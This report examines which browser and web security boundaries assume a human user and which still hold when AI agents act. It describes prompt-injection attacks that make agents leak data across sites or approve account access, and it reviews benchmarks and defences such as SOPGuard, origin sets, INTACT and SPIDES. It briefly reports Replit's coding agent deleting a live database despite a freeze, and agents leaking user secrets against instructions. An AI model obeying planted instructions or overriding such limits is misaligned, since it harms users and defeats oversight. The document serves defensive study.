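# Which security boundaries assume a human user, and which still hold when an AI agent is the operator

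## What does it mean for a security boundary to assume a person?

Many protections in computing rely on a person to do part of the work. A browser shows a full-page warning, and the person decides whether to turn back. A bank sends a code to a phone, and the account holder types it in. Such protections assume that the person will notice, understand or do certain things. AI agents now do much of the person's part. An agent is software driven by a language model that takes actions, such as clicking, typing or running commands, to carry out a person's request.

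An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in or attached agent that can read and operate pages for the user. Examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) separates native agentic browsers, where the agent is part of the browser, from tools such as Browser Use that control an ordinary browser from outside. Both work in much the same way. Code around the model, known as the harness, sends it the page as text, a screenshot or both. The model replies with an action, such as a click on a numbered element. The harness performs the action, then sends the model the updated page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent also keeps a record of what it has read, so a card number from one site may still be available to it when it opens the next.

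A security boundary is a rule, enforced by some part of a system, that limits what one party can read from or do to another. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, which set out the flaws the company intends to fix, use a narrower definition, in which a boundary separates the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes the same-origin policy, which keeps websites apart inside a browser, but not User Account Control, the dialog that asks for an administrator's consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft classes User Account Control as defence in depth and by default issues no security update when someone finds a way around it. The wider definition is more useful for agents, because people depend on consent dialogs, warnings and login codes whether or not a vendor commits to fixing ways around them.

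### The confused deputy and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of a program misusing its authority. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

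Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using. He does not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct when its programmers wrote it. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

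An agent in a logged-in browser is in roughly the same position as the compiler, because it holds the user's authority and takes in material from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads, which the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and has no internal separation between instructions and material to read. A candidate's CV can therefore contain hidden text that a recruiter's model follows as instructions.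 David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can reach when an injection succeeds, since they may never be able to rule out injection.

### Three jobs that designs give to people

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), the standard statement of the human role, Cranor advises keeping people out of security-critical functions wherever possible, because they tire, get bored and make mistakes. But some functions are hard to automate. A person may know the context that makes an email attachment suspicious, someone has to insert and remove a smartcard, and a system that admits only certain people usually needs them to take part in the login.

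Cranor models the human role as a response to a communication, which may be a warning, a notice, a status indicator, training or a policy. For a warning to work, the person has to notice it, attend to it for long enough, understand it, know what to do about it, and be willing and able to act. Each step can fail. One eye-tracking study that Cranor cites found that most users never looked for the browser's lock icon. The framework is part of a four-step process in which designers find the tasks that depend on people, automate those that software can do better, work out how the remaining ones fail, and then support the people who perform them. Agents also automate tasks that depend on people, but the boundary's designer did not choose this automation and may not know about it.

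For the purpose of judging what agents change, it helps to divide the human role into three jobs.

The first is carrying data between places that software is not allowed to connect. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but a person can copy a delivery address from one and paste it into the other. Wang and colleagues say this manual transfer was never a violation, because the user knows about and authorises it. Leaving that channel open was an acceptable risk while a person moved a few items at a time by hand.

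The job that Cranor's framework describes best is judging warnings and requests. *User Agents*, a note that the web standards body W3C (2026) published in October, still leaves much of this job to the user, including granting permissions, selecting local files, and responding when the browser flags a risky page. The note counts both browsers and generative AI systems that act on websites for people as user agents. Software that is supposed to protect the user may therefore also be making the decisions that this protection depends on.

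The remaining job is to prove presence or humanity by doing something. Browsers record when the user has just clicked or typed, which is called user activation, and require it before a page may do certain things, such as open a pop-up. A CAPTCHA similarly requires the user to pass a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Comprehension hardly matters for either. The click or solved puzzle serves as evidence that a person is there, but an agent can supply that evidence when no one is present.

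### A test for survival

A security boundary still holds when an AI agent replaces the human user if code enforces it no matter who is acting, and if no text the agent reads can stop the code from enforcing it. It partly holds if only one of its functions meets that test. For example, the same-origin policy partly holds in a browser where scripts still cannot read data across sites but the agent can carry that data from one site to another.

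Both conditions have support in recent security writing. David C asks for deterministic safeguards outside the model, and Iqbal wants oversight to sit "in code that page content cannot persuade". Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, distinguish what an agent cannot do because of how the browser is built from what it will not do because of how its model was trained. In their tests of seven agentic browsers, Firefox's AI feature received only the text of the outer page when the user pressed a summary button, so no wording on that page could make it read an embedded one. ChatGPT Atlas without its agent mode sometimes included embedded content in early trials but not in later ones, which made the researchers suspect that the behavior came from training. They could not always tell from their experiments whether an agent was unable to do something or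 was refusing to, so an agent declining an attack in a trial does not show that a boundary holds.

The test covers only what an outsider can make an agent reach, and an agent may still shop badly within those bounds. At a W3C meeting on agentic browsing, one participant asked what a price cap would do against a shop that steers the agent towards a slightly overpriced product, according to the draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). The user would pay too much even though nothing had crossed the boundary. The participant added that people differ in their defences against marketing, whereas a trick that works on one copy of an agent could work on all of them.

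### One errand, nine boundaries

Suppose somebody asks an agent to compare laptops at several shops and buy one. The table follows the errand in order.

| Point in the errand | Boundary | What the designer expected a person to do | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts up | Sandbox: an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs software can reach | Choose what to run and which files to open to it | Judging |
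| A shop has a bad certificate or somebody has reported it as dangerous | Interstitial warning: a full-page notice before the site loads | Read the warning and turn back | Judging |
| A shop looks right but is an imitation | Address bar and phishing recognition | Look at the address and notice the mismatch | Judging |
| A shop screens out automated visitors | CAPTCHA, or a risk score: a hidden estimate of how likely a visitor is to be legitimate | Solve the puzzle, and browse the way people do | Presence |
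| A shop asks for the user's location or tries to open a pop-up | Permission prompt; user activation | Decide whether the shop needs it; click on purpose | Judging and presence |
| Details from one shop are useful at the next | Same-origin policy | Carry across only what is meant for the second shop | Carrying |
| The chosen shop wants a login | Password; second factor, such as a one-time code; passkey, a key held on a device that signs only for its own site | Remember the password, read the code, unlock the device | Presence |
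| The agent is ready to order | Approval prompt: the agent asks its user to allow one action | Compare the order with the original request | Judging |
| The bank or shop asks for confirmation | Payment confirmation | Check the payee and the amount, then agree | Judging and presence |

Only the approval prompt was designed for a user who is not the operator. Designers of the other boundaries assumed the two were the same person, so the human checks can all disappear at once when an agent takes over. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers built a fake Walmart shop and sent Comet to order an Apple Watch from it. In some runs, the agent entered the stored address and card number and completed the order within seconds, without checking with the user. A person placing the same order could have noticed the web address, hesitated over the card form, or reconsidered before the final click.

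### Two earlier catalogues

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers a US government consultation on agent security. It reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Two earlier works name specific mechanisms that agents get past.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) ends with a table of five web defenses. Content Security Policy restricts where a page may load scripts from, and script filters remove code from user comments, but a planted instruction is plain prose and contains no code for either to block. The same-origin policy restricts scripts, while an agent can move between sites as freely as the user. Session management protects login data from theft, but an attacker who can direct a logged-in agent doesn't need to steal it. File isolation gives a web page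 only the files a person picks, but some agents can access files themselves.

The losses are less uniform than the table suggests. The script filters still remove scripts, and the last two entries depend on where the agent runs. In Shapira and colleagues' classification, an extension in the user's browser inherits that browser's logins, a fresh browser on the user's machine starts without them but can reach local files, and an isolated remote browser starts with neither logins nor local file access. Their experiments measured whole attacks, with success rates of 80 to 100 per cent, and did not test the five mechanisms separately. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old.

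Iqbal lists three lost protections: the isolation between origins, the defences against injected content, and the human in the loop. All three relied on a person, though only the last mentions one. Isolation still allowed the user to carry information between origins. Filters could let plain text through because a browser does not act on prose, and a human reader would weigh it before acting. The two works disagree somewhat about the cause. Shapira and colleagues stress the privileges and trust given to agents, which suggests removing privileges. Iqbal attributes the damage to the harness flattening a page into text or an image and losing track of who wrote which part. Iqbal's proposed system, INTACT, restores that record.

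### Replacing the user or working under supervision

An agent can do the laptop errand while its user is out, or while the user watches and approves. Results from one arrangement do not carry over to the other. *Mind the Web* assumes that nobody is watching. OpenAI's Operator agent usually asked before submitting anything. But in one trial, the user said they would be away and told it to handle the task end to end, and a planted instruction got it to post a comment without asking. Shapira and colleagues found this much harder to achieve when the user's request didn't include that statement.

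Studies that test the person as well as the agent have found mixed results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Programming differs from shopping, but an agent that puts the wrong laptop in the basket makes a similar error, since nothing visibly fails.

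Supervision also includes more than watching the agent work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Limits set beforehand hold only if something enforces them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites the case of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The arrangement can also change over time. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to step back as their confidence in the agent grew, so a user who begins by supervising every purchase may be supervising none of them some weeks later.

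## Does the same-origin policy still keep websites apart?

The same-origin policy still keeps scripts on different websites apart. It does much less to stop an agent from reading one site and typing what it read into another. Several agentic browsers allow this, and researchers who tested agents in 2026 found private information crossing between sites, sometimes when no page contained malicious text.

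### How a browser compares two pages

The policy dates from 1995, by the University of Washington's account, and rests on a simple comparison. Every web page *w* has an origin, which Wang and colleagues write as

*o*(*w*) = (scheme, host, port)

The scheme is usually http or https, and the host is the full name of the server. The port is a number that most addresses leave out, and the browser then uses 80 for http and 443 for https. When a script on page *k* requests data belonging to page *s*, the browser allows it only if *o*(*k*) = *o*(*s*), meaning all three parts match.

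Suppose the data belong to a shop's order page, `https://www.laptops.example/orders`, whose origin is (https, www.laptops.example, 443). Scripts on four other pages ask for them.

| Page running the script | Scheme | Host | Port | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://www.laptops.example/help` | https | www.laptops.example | 443 | Allowed |
| `http://www.laptops.example/orders` | http | www.laptops.example | 80 | Denied |
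| `https://laptops.example/orders` | https | laptops.example | 443 | Denied |
| `https://www.laptops.example:8443/orders` | https | www.laptops.example | 8443 | Denied |

The check ignores the path after the host name, so the help page passes. The http address fails because its scheme and port differ, although a reader would take it for the same page. The address without "www" also fails, even though it probably belongs to the same organisation, because the browser compares host names and doesn't check who owns them. A site can choose to share data with another origin. If it hasn't, the check gives the same result whether a person or an AI agent is using the browser, and no wording on a page can change that.

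### From copy and paste to an automatic channel

The origin comparison applies only to software that moves data by itself, so a user's own copying and pasting never violated the policy. The user also limits the damage copying can do, without any programmer's help, by choosing one item for a reason and looking at the page that will receive it.

When an agent copies data between sites, the user may not know, because they asked for an errand and left the individual transfers to the agent. If the agent takes a delivery address from its record of the first shop and types it into a form at the second, no script on the second site has requested anything from the first, so the browser does not compare their origins.

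The security firm Trail of Bits mapped this route in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, where the language model usually runs
- the browsing origins, with each website a separate zone
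- the external network, including any site an attacker controls

The same-origin policy separates the sites an AI agent browses from one another. The agent's chat context exchanges data with all of them, so it can link two sites that aren't allowed to connect directly.

Trail of Bits names four kinds of unwanted data transfer. Untrusted text can enter the chat context ("injection"), and so can private data from a site where the user is logged in ("context in"). Data can also move from the chat context into the user's browsing, for example when the agent logs the user in somewhere ("reverse context in"). Finally, any request the agent makes can carry data from the chat context to the external network ("context out"). Some of these transfers are part of ordinary use, since an agent can't summarise a mailbox without reading it.

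The damage comes from combinations. Injection and context out together leaked the contents of a chat. When the testers also used context in, they could retrieve data from other sites where the user was logged in. In another test, injection and reverse context in silently logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders cannot check whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

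### Violations with and without an attacker

Wang and colleagues call the page that supplies the data the "source" and the page that receives the data the "sink". They distinguish passive violations, which need no attacker, from proactive violations, in which someone has planted text on the sink.

In their example of a passive violation, a page contains a frame, which is another page embedded in it, from a different origin. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on it. The agent summarises everything it can see, so the frame's contents end up in the outer page's text box. The user never asked for data to move between origins and may not have realised that the page had two.

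In a proactive violation, the user first has the agent handle private information on the source, then sends the agent to the sink for an unrelated task. A prompt injection on the sink gets the agent to copy the private information there from its record of earlier pages. Wang and colleagues compare the planted text to a script, because it makes the browser do something the page's author wants. Cross-site scripting, an older attack, requires the attacker to get real code running inside the source site, but a proactive violation can work even if the source site has no flaws. The attacker only needs to own the sink page or be able to post a comment on it.

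### How often agents broke the policy in SOPBench

To measure both kinds, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench. Its ten categories of source page are ones where people keep private information:

- online shopping, banking, airlines, insurance and pharmacies
- email, calendars and messages
- recruitment portals and document workspaces

The five categories of sink are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, with invented personal data, and a few are saved copies of real ones. The researchers tested five agentic browsers: the research systems VisualWebArena and SeeAct, the open-source BrowserOS, and the commercial products Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. The browsers ran on six models in various combinations. A run counted as a violation only if the text written into the sink exactly matched the private data the attack targeted.

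Every browser leaked data when tested with injections that the researchers wrote by hand. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of its 150 runs. Rates varied widely with the sink. BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked to Reddit in 3 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the source, but it leaked to Google Forms in every run for nine sources and in 81 per cent of runs for the tenth. One likely reason is that forms normally ask for information, so a request for personal details doesn't look unusual there. The attacker in the benchmark could also control the whole form, but only a comment or post on the other sites.

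When the researchers used software to refine the injections over repeated trials, the low Reddit figures rose to between 31 and 73 per cent for the same browser and model. They tried this only on the open-source browsers. Comet and Atlas had to be operated by hand, so each pairing of source and sink was run only three times, compared with 100 for the other browsers. The totals for the commercial browsers are good evidence that leaks were common, but three runs are too few to show much about any individual pairing.

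In the passive tests, BrowserOS leaked data in every run with all three models, but only when the source was in a frame inside the sink. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that frames from other sites seldom contain secrets on today's web, because many sites refuse to appear inside other pages or browsers withhold the login cookies that would personalise them. The passive test therefore demonstrates a real gap, but few users would encounter it in this form.

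The zero for separate pages depends partly on what counts as a leak. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied what agents reveal through their choices. In one scenario, an agent reads a trade union's membership list for its user and later registers the user for a community event. The user has told the agent not to share personal details with any website. The event site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation, and both routes work equally well. Agents that had read the list chose the union's route in 90.3 per cent of sessions, revealing the user's membership to the event site.

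Across 20 such scenarios and six models, agents carrying a secret revealed it in 61.1 per cent of sessions. Nobody had planted instructions, and the browser enforced the same-origin policy correctly throughout. Even when the agent had written in its own memory that it must not share the information, it revealed the secret in 56.7 per cent of those sessions. SOPBench would not have counted these leaks, because no private text appeared on the second site. Shahriar and colleagues designed the second site so that each possible secret had a matching option, and few real sites match a user's private life so closely. But an agent that resists every injection could still leak a secret on a site that does.

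### What seven browsers allowed in early 2026

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven commercial products treat the boundary. Each test page named different animals that a fictional Alice liked. In the main test, only the embedded frame mentioned horses, so an agent that included horses when asked which animals Alice liked had read the frame.

| Browser | Reads a frame from another origin | Types into pages | Outcome |
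|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Full demonstration of data theft |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, using Auto Browse | Preconditions present |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Preconditions present |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Preconditions present |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Asks to switch to agent mode | More restricted |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | More restricted |
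| Edge with Copilot | No | No | More restricted |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | More restricted |

In the full demonstration, a test page got Atlas to read a frame from another origin and submit its contents to the page's owner. The researchers also got the reverse attack to work, in which the frame took data from the page around it. This is more worrying because pages holding private data often carry advertisements from elsewhere.

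In Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the agent could both read across origins and send out what it read. The models declined to follow the simple instructions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner placed in web pages. The researchers did not try anything more sophisticated, so they reported only that an attack would work if an injection succeeded. In June of the same year, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had used injections to bypass the guardrails of some AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet.

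Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome also read text from password fields that the screen showed only as dots. When asked late in the experiments what it knew about Alice, Comet combined animals from pages the researchers had visited at different times. This kind of memory can carry false information between sites too. For example, an agent that summarises a fake bank site might later give that site's phone number as the bank's.

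The restrictions make these products safer but less useful. An agent that can't type into a page can't submit stolen data through a form, but it also can't buy a laptop for the user. The restrictions are also uneven. Copilot in Edge ignored frames entirely, yet it was the only agent that read tabs from different origins without the user selecting them. Brave, Chrome and Claude for Chrome asked for permission first.

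Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity also declined and that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, while the researchers' paper lists all three as not having replied. On their web page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner list Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that had not replied. The first mention is probably a slip for Perplexity. The university also notes that the research was partly funded by gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was one of those tested.

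### Is the policy now only as strong as the agent?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy's strength is "reduced to the strength of the agent's defenses against prompt injections". This does not apply to Firefox's AI mode, which lacks that kind of access. The conclusion may overstate the protection that remains in other browsers, since the agents in *AgentTell* gave away secrets without any injection. If it holds for deliberate attacks, though, an agent highly resistant to prompt injection would restore most of the protection users have lost.

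The strongest evidence for such resistance comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. It covered two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions current on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or handing over login details.

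| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, averaged | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Auto mode adds a scan of incoming content for planted instructions and a classifier that reviews each action. Claude's rate was almost as low without these safeguards, which suggests that most of the resistance came from the models themselves. These rates are far below those in SOPBench, where the newest model tested was GPT-5.5.

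The evaluation is limited evidence about the same-origin policy because its published rates combine many kinds of harm, without a separate figure for data crossing between origins. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the reported set. A real attacker would tune them against the model in use, and SOPBench showed how much refining an attack can add to its success. Both products reached the web through a plain browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, so a complete product might do better than these figures. Anthropic had earlier tested its Chrome extension's safeguards separately, with an adaptive attacker that got 100 attempts in each environment. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

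Zero successes also don't prove that these attacks never work. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But ten runs of the same scenario are not really independent, and counting each scenario once raises that upper limit to about 4 per cent.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attempt on a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm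 Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. But someone who posts on a busy page can reach thousands of agents at almost no cost, so even a 2 per cent success rate could be worthwhile to an attacker.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), published in October, reports contrary evidence from tests of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in an open-source browser framework. Text on one origin led the agents to change access to the user's account on another. In some runs the agent approved a third party's request for access, and in others it registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The user had authorised neither action. With no added defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, but in none of the 92 runs with harmless text in the same place.

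Hossen then instructed Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise such a grant, but seven of ten attacks on the access request still succeeded. With the same instruction and a differently worded version of the pages, only one in ten succeeded. The agent's resistance to injection thus varied sharply with the wording of the page, which has no bearing on the user's security.

Hossen's models are older or smaller than the ones Trajectory Labs tested, which could account for much of the gap between 100 per cent and zero. The attacks also differed, and nobody has yet run both sets on the same models. The results do support Roesner and Kohlbrenner's view that the protection now comes from the model. The latest Claude models may protect users well, but only those who choose them, whereas the browser's check on scripts protects everyone who uses the browser.

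### Scripts are still bound

None of the leaks in SOPBench or *AgentTell* involved a script reading another origin's data. A malicious page still can't use its own scripts to read a mailbox open in the next tab, whether a person or an agent opened it. Browsers reinforce this rule with site isolation, which puts each website in its own process so a flaw in the software that displays one site does not automatically expose the others.

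An agent can weaken even this protection if the browser lets it run scripts. Claude for Chrome, an extension with access to every site, ran JavaScript both in a page and in a frame from another origin when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it to. In one of their demonstrations, it followed instructions in a frame and, after the user confirmed the action, altered the surrounding page, which the frame's own scripts could not have done. Agents can also weaken site isolation. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions. They found that in all nine, an attacker who had already taken over one page's process could use the agent to reach other sites.

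## Can website separation be rebuilt for agents?

After the browser tests of early 2026, the University of Washington reported that there was no clear way to fix the problem without giving up what agentic browsers can do. Three research prototypes from later that year come closer to a fix. Each adds checks around the agent, and Google had already begun building its own checks into Chrome. In their developers' tests, the prototypes stopped most or all of the attacks they were built for. SPIDES, the prototype with the broadest guarantee, also depends most on outside help, because websites would have to label their pages for it.

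### Following data by its origin

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, applies the same-origin comparison to text that the agent types. It has five parts:

1. A label database runs alongside the agent's record of the task. Each entry holds a piece of data, the origins it came from, and the earlier entries that went into it.
2. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content with that page's origin.
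3. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard works out which entries it used and gives the result all of their origins.
4. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's.
5. If any of them differ, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a dialog that names the origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

Suppose the agent reads a laptop's price at two shops and calculates the average. The average carries both shops' origins, so SOPGuard asks the user before the agent types it into a form at either shop. In general, a result *d* derived from items *d*₁ to *d*ₙ has the origins

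*O*(*d*) = *O*(*d*₁) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*d*ₙ)

and SOPGuard asks before the agent types it into page *k* unless every origin in *O*(*d*) equals *o*(*k*).

Tracing a result back to its sources is the hard part. SOPGuard asks the language model which entries it used to produce each new text. Labeling every new text with the origins of all the pages visited so far would raise false alarms about almost anything the agent typed after leaving the first site. Wang and colleagues scored the model's answers by dividing the number of origins that both the model and human annotators named by the number that either named. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, this score averaged at least 0.955 for data from two to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

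SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with and without planted instructions, not counting transfers the user approved. The researchers also tried five tools that detect planted instructions, and none was a good substitute. WebSentinel, which detected them best, missed at most 1 per cent of the attack pages but also flagged between 6 and 44 per cent of clean ones, depending on the site. Such tools also can't help when an agent leaks data without planted instructions.

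SOPGuard's weak point is that the model supplies some of the labels and also reads the attacker's text. An injection could try to convince the model that a stolen address came from the current page. If it succeeded, the origins would match and no dialog would appear. In 100 test cases, hand-written attacks of this kind had almost no effect. Automatically refined ones succeeded slightly more often but needed far more attempts. SOPGuard therefore only partly meets the condition that no text can stop the check from working. It also compares only text, so it would probably miss secrets that an agent reveals through its choices, as in *AgentTell*.

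### Limiting a task to certain sites

Google's design for Chrome restricts which sites the agent can use during a task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists, called origin sets, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent may read pages on either list, but may click and type only on read-writable ones. For the laptop errand, a review site might be read-only and the shops read-writable, while the user's webmail would be on neither list. The browser can block content that comes from unlisted origins, including embedded frames, before it reaches the model.

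In Chrome, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. A separate model must approve any other origin before the agent can open it. When the agent composes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because private data can be written into an address.

Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the page's content. If it rejects the action, the main model has to plan again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures. Neither the critic nor the gating function reads web pages, so a page's text can't reach them directly. But the main model does read pages, and the critic could approve a harmful action it proposes if the action looks relevant.

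The origin sets limit leaks but don't rule them out. An agent can still carry data from any readable site to any writable one, so a dishonest shop on the list could receive details from another shop. The sets do prevent an injection on the shop's page from sending the agent to an unrelated mailbox.

Chrome's first release was simpler than this design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that it tracked only the read-writable set. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome around that time and found that its agent could read a frame from another origin, which is consistent with a version that had no separate limits on reading.

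*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that by April, Google's security team was adjusting the defences in response to real use and had built more attack datasets to test them. The latest description, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), lists the critic and the limit to task-relevant origins among Chrome's protections, and adds that Chrome's History now marks pages the agent opened in the background. It does not mention the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now limits reading as Parker described. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate, so they don't allow a direct comparison with the prototypes.

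Origin sets also don't distinguish between actions on a permitted site. Viewing a laptop and ordering ten of them involve the same origin. Chrome leaves that distinction to the critic and to user confirmations. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a site. A request to place an order has a fixed meaning, unlike a click at a certain point on the screen, so a rule could allow only orders below 50 dollars. Each site would need to publish a list of what its requests do. *ceLLMate* also doesn't track whether planted text influenced a request that the rules allow.

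### Deciding about one page element at a time

Origin sets don't separate content written by different authors on the same page. INTACT, Iqbal's prototype, separates it by working with page elements such as links, buttons and paragraphs.

As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element and what the element can do under the web's own rules. For example, a link can open another page and a text box can accept typing, but an ordinary paragraph can do neither.

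INTACT then has the model choose the part of the page that suits the task and go through it one element at a time. For each element, the model receives the user's request, the element, and a log of earlier steps that contains no text from other elements. It decides whether to click, type, select or do nothing. The harness carries out the action only on that element, and only if the element allows it. The harness asks the user before acting on any element that a third party created or changed.

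In one example, the user wants to search a shop for paper towels. When the model reaches the search button, it can see from the log that it has just typed something into the same form, so it clicks the button without needing to see the text box again.

In another example, a checkout page contains a payment company's embedded form, and the company adds a hidden field for the names of the items in the basket. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, copied the names into the field. INTACT's model never received the basket and the hidden field together, so it had no names to copy.

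Iqbal tested both planners on copies of 1,091 real web pages, with one attack inserted into each. He instructed the model, gpt-6-luna, to follow planted instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task, so the test measured the planners' design rather than the model's resistance. The conventional planner followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent got through the planner, and each of those could at most have led to a consent request. In nearly all of these cases, the attacker's element invited an action, often with a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

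INTACT has two gaps that matter for shopping. It trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, so it treats a customer review as the shop's content, and a link in the review would not trigger a consent request. Iqbal also excluded attacks that span several pages. The results therefore don't show whether INTACT would stop the transfers between sites in SOPBench.

### Labelling data by trust and by reader

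*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses information-flow control, which labels data by its source and permitted readers and blocks actions that would violate those labels. Each label records whether the site's operator vouches for the content and who may read it. SPIDES accepts labels only from sites whose operators the user has listed as trusted, and it treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

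The researchers give the example of a shop page selling earbuds that contains a price, a saved payment card and a customer review in which someone has planted an instruction.

| Item on the page | Operator's label | What an ordinary agent receives | What the SPIDES agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds, £79.00 | Trusted; anyone may read it | The text | The text |
| Customer review | Untrusted; anyone may read it | The text, including the planted instruction | A placeholder |
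| Saved card | Trusted; only the user and the shop may read it | The text | A placeholder |

The agent's context, meaning everything it has been shown so far, also has a label. It starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides an item if showing it would make the context's label stricter. If *C* is the set of permitted readers for the context and *R* is the set for the item, it hides the item when

*C* ⊄ *R*, or when the context is trusted and the item is not.

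At the start, *C* includes everyone. The card has a smaller set of readers, so SPIDES hides it. Everyone can read the review, but it is untrusted, so SPIDES hides that too.

The agent can still use hidden items. It can put the card's placeholder into a form, and the harness fills in the real number. It can ask a second model with no tools to summarise the review, but the summary comes back as another placeholder. If the agent needs to read an item directly, it can reveal the item, which tightens the context's label. An untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted, and a private item reduces the permitted readers to *C* ∩ *R*.

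SPIDES applies two tests to actions:
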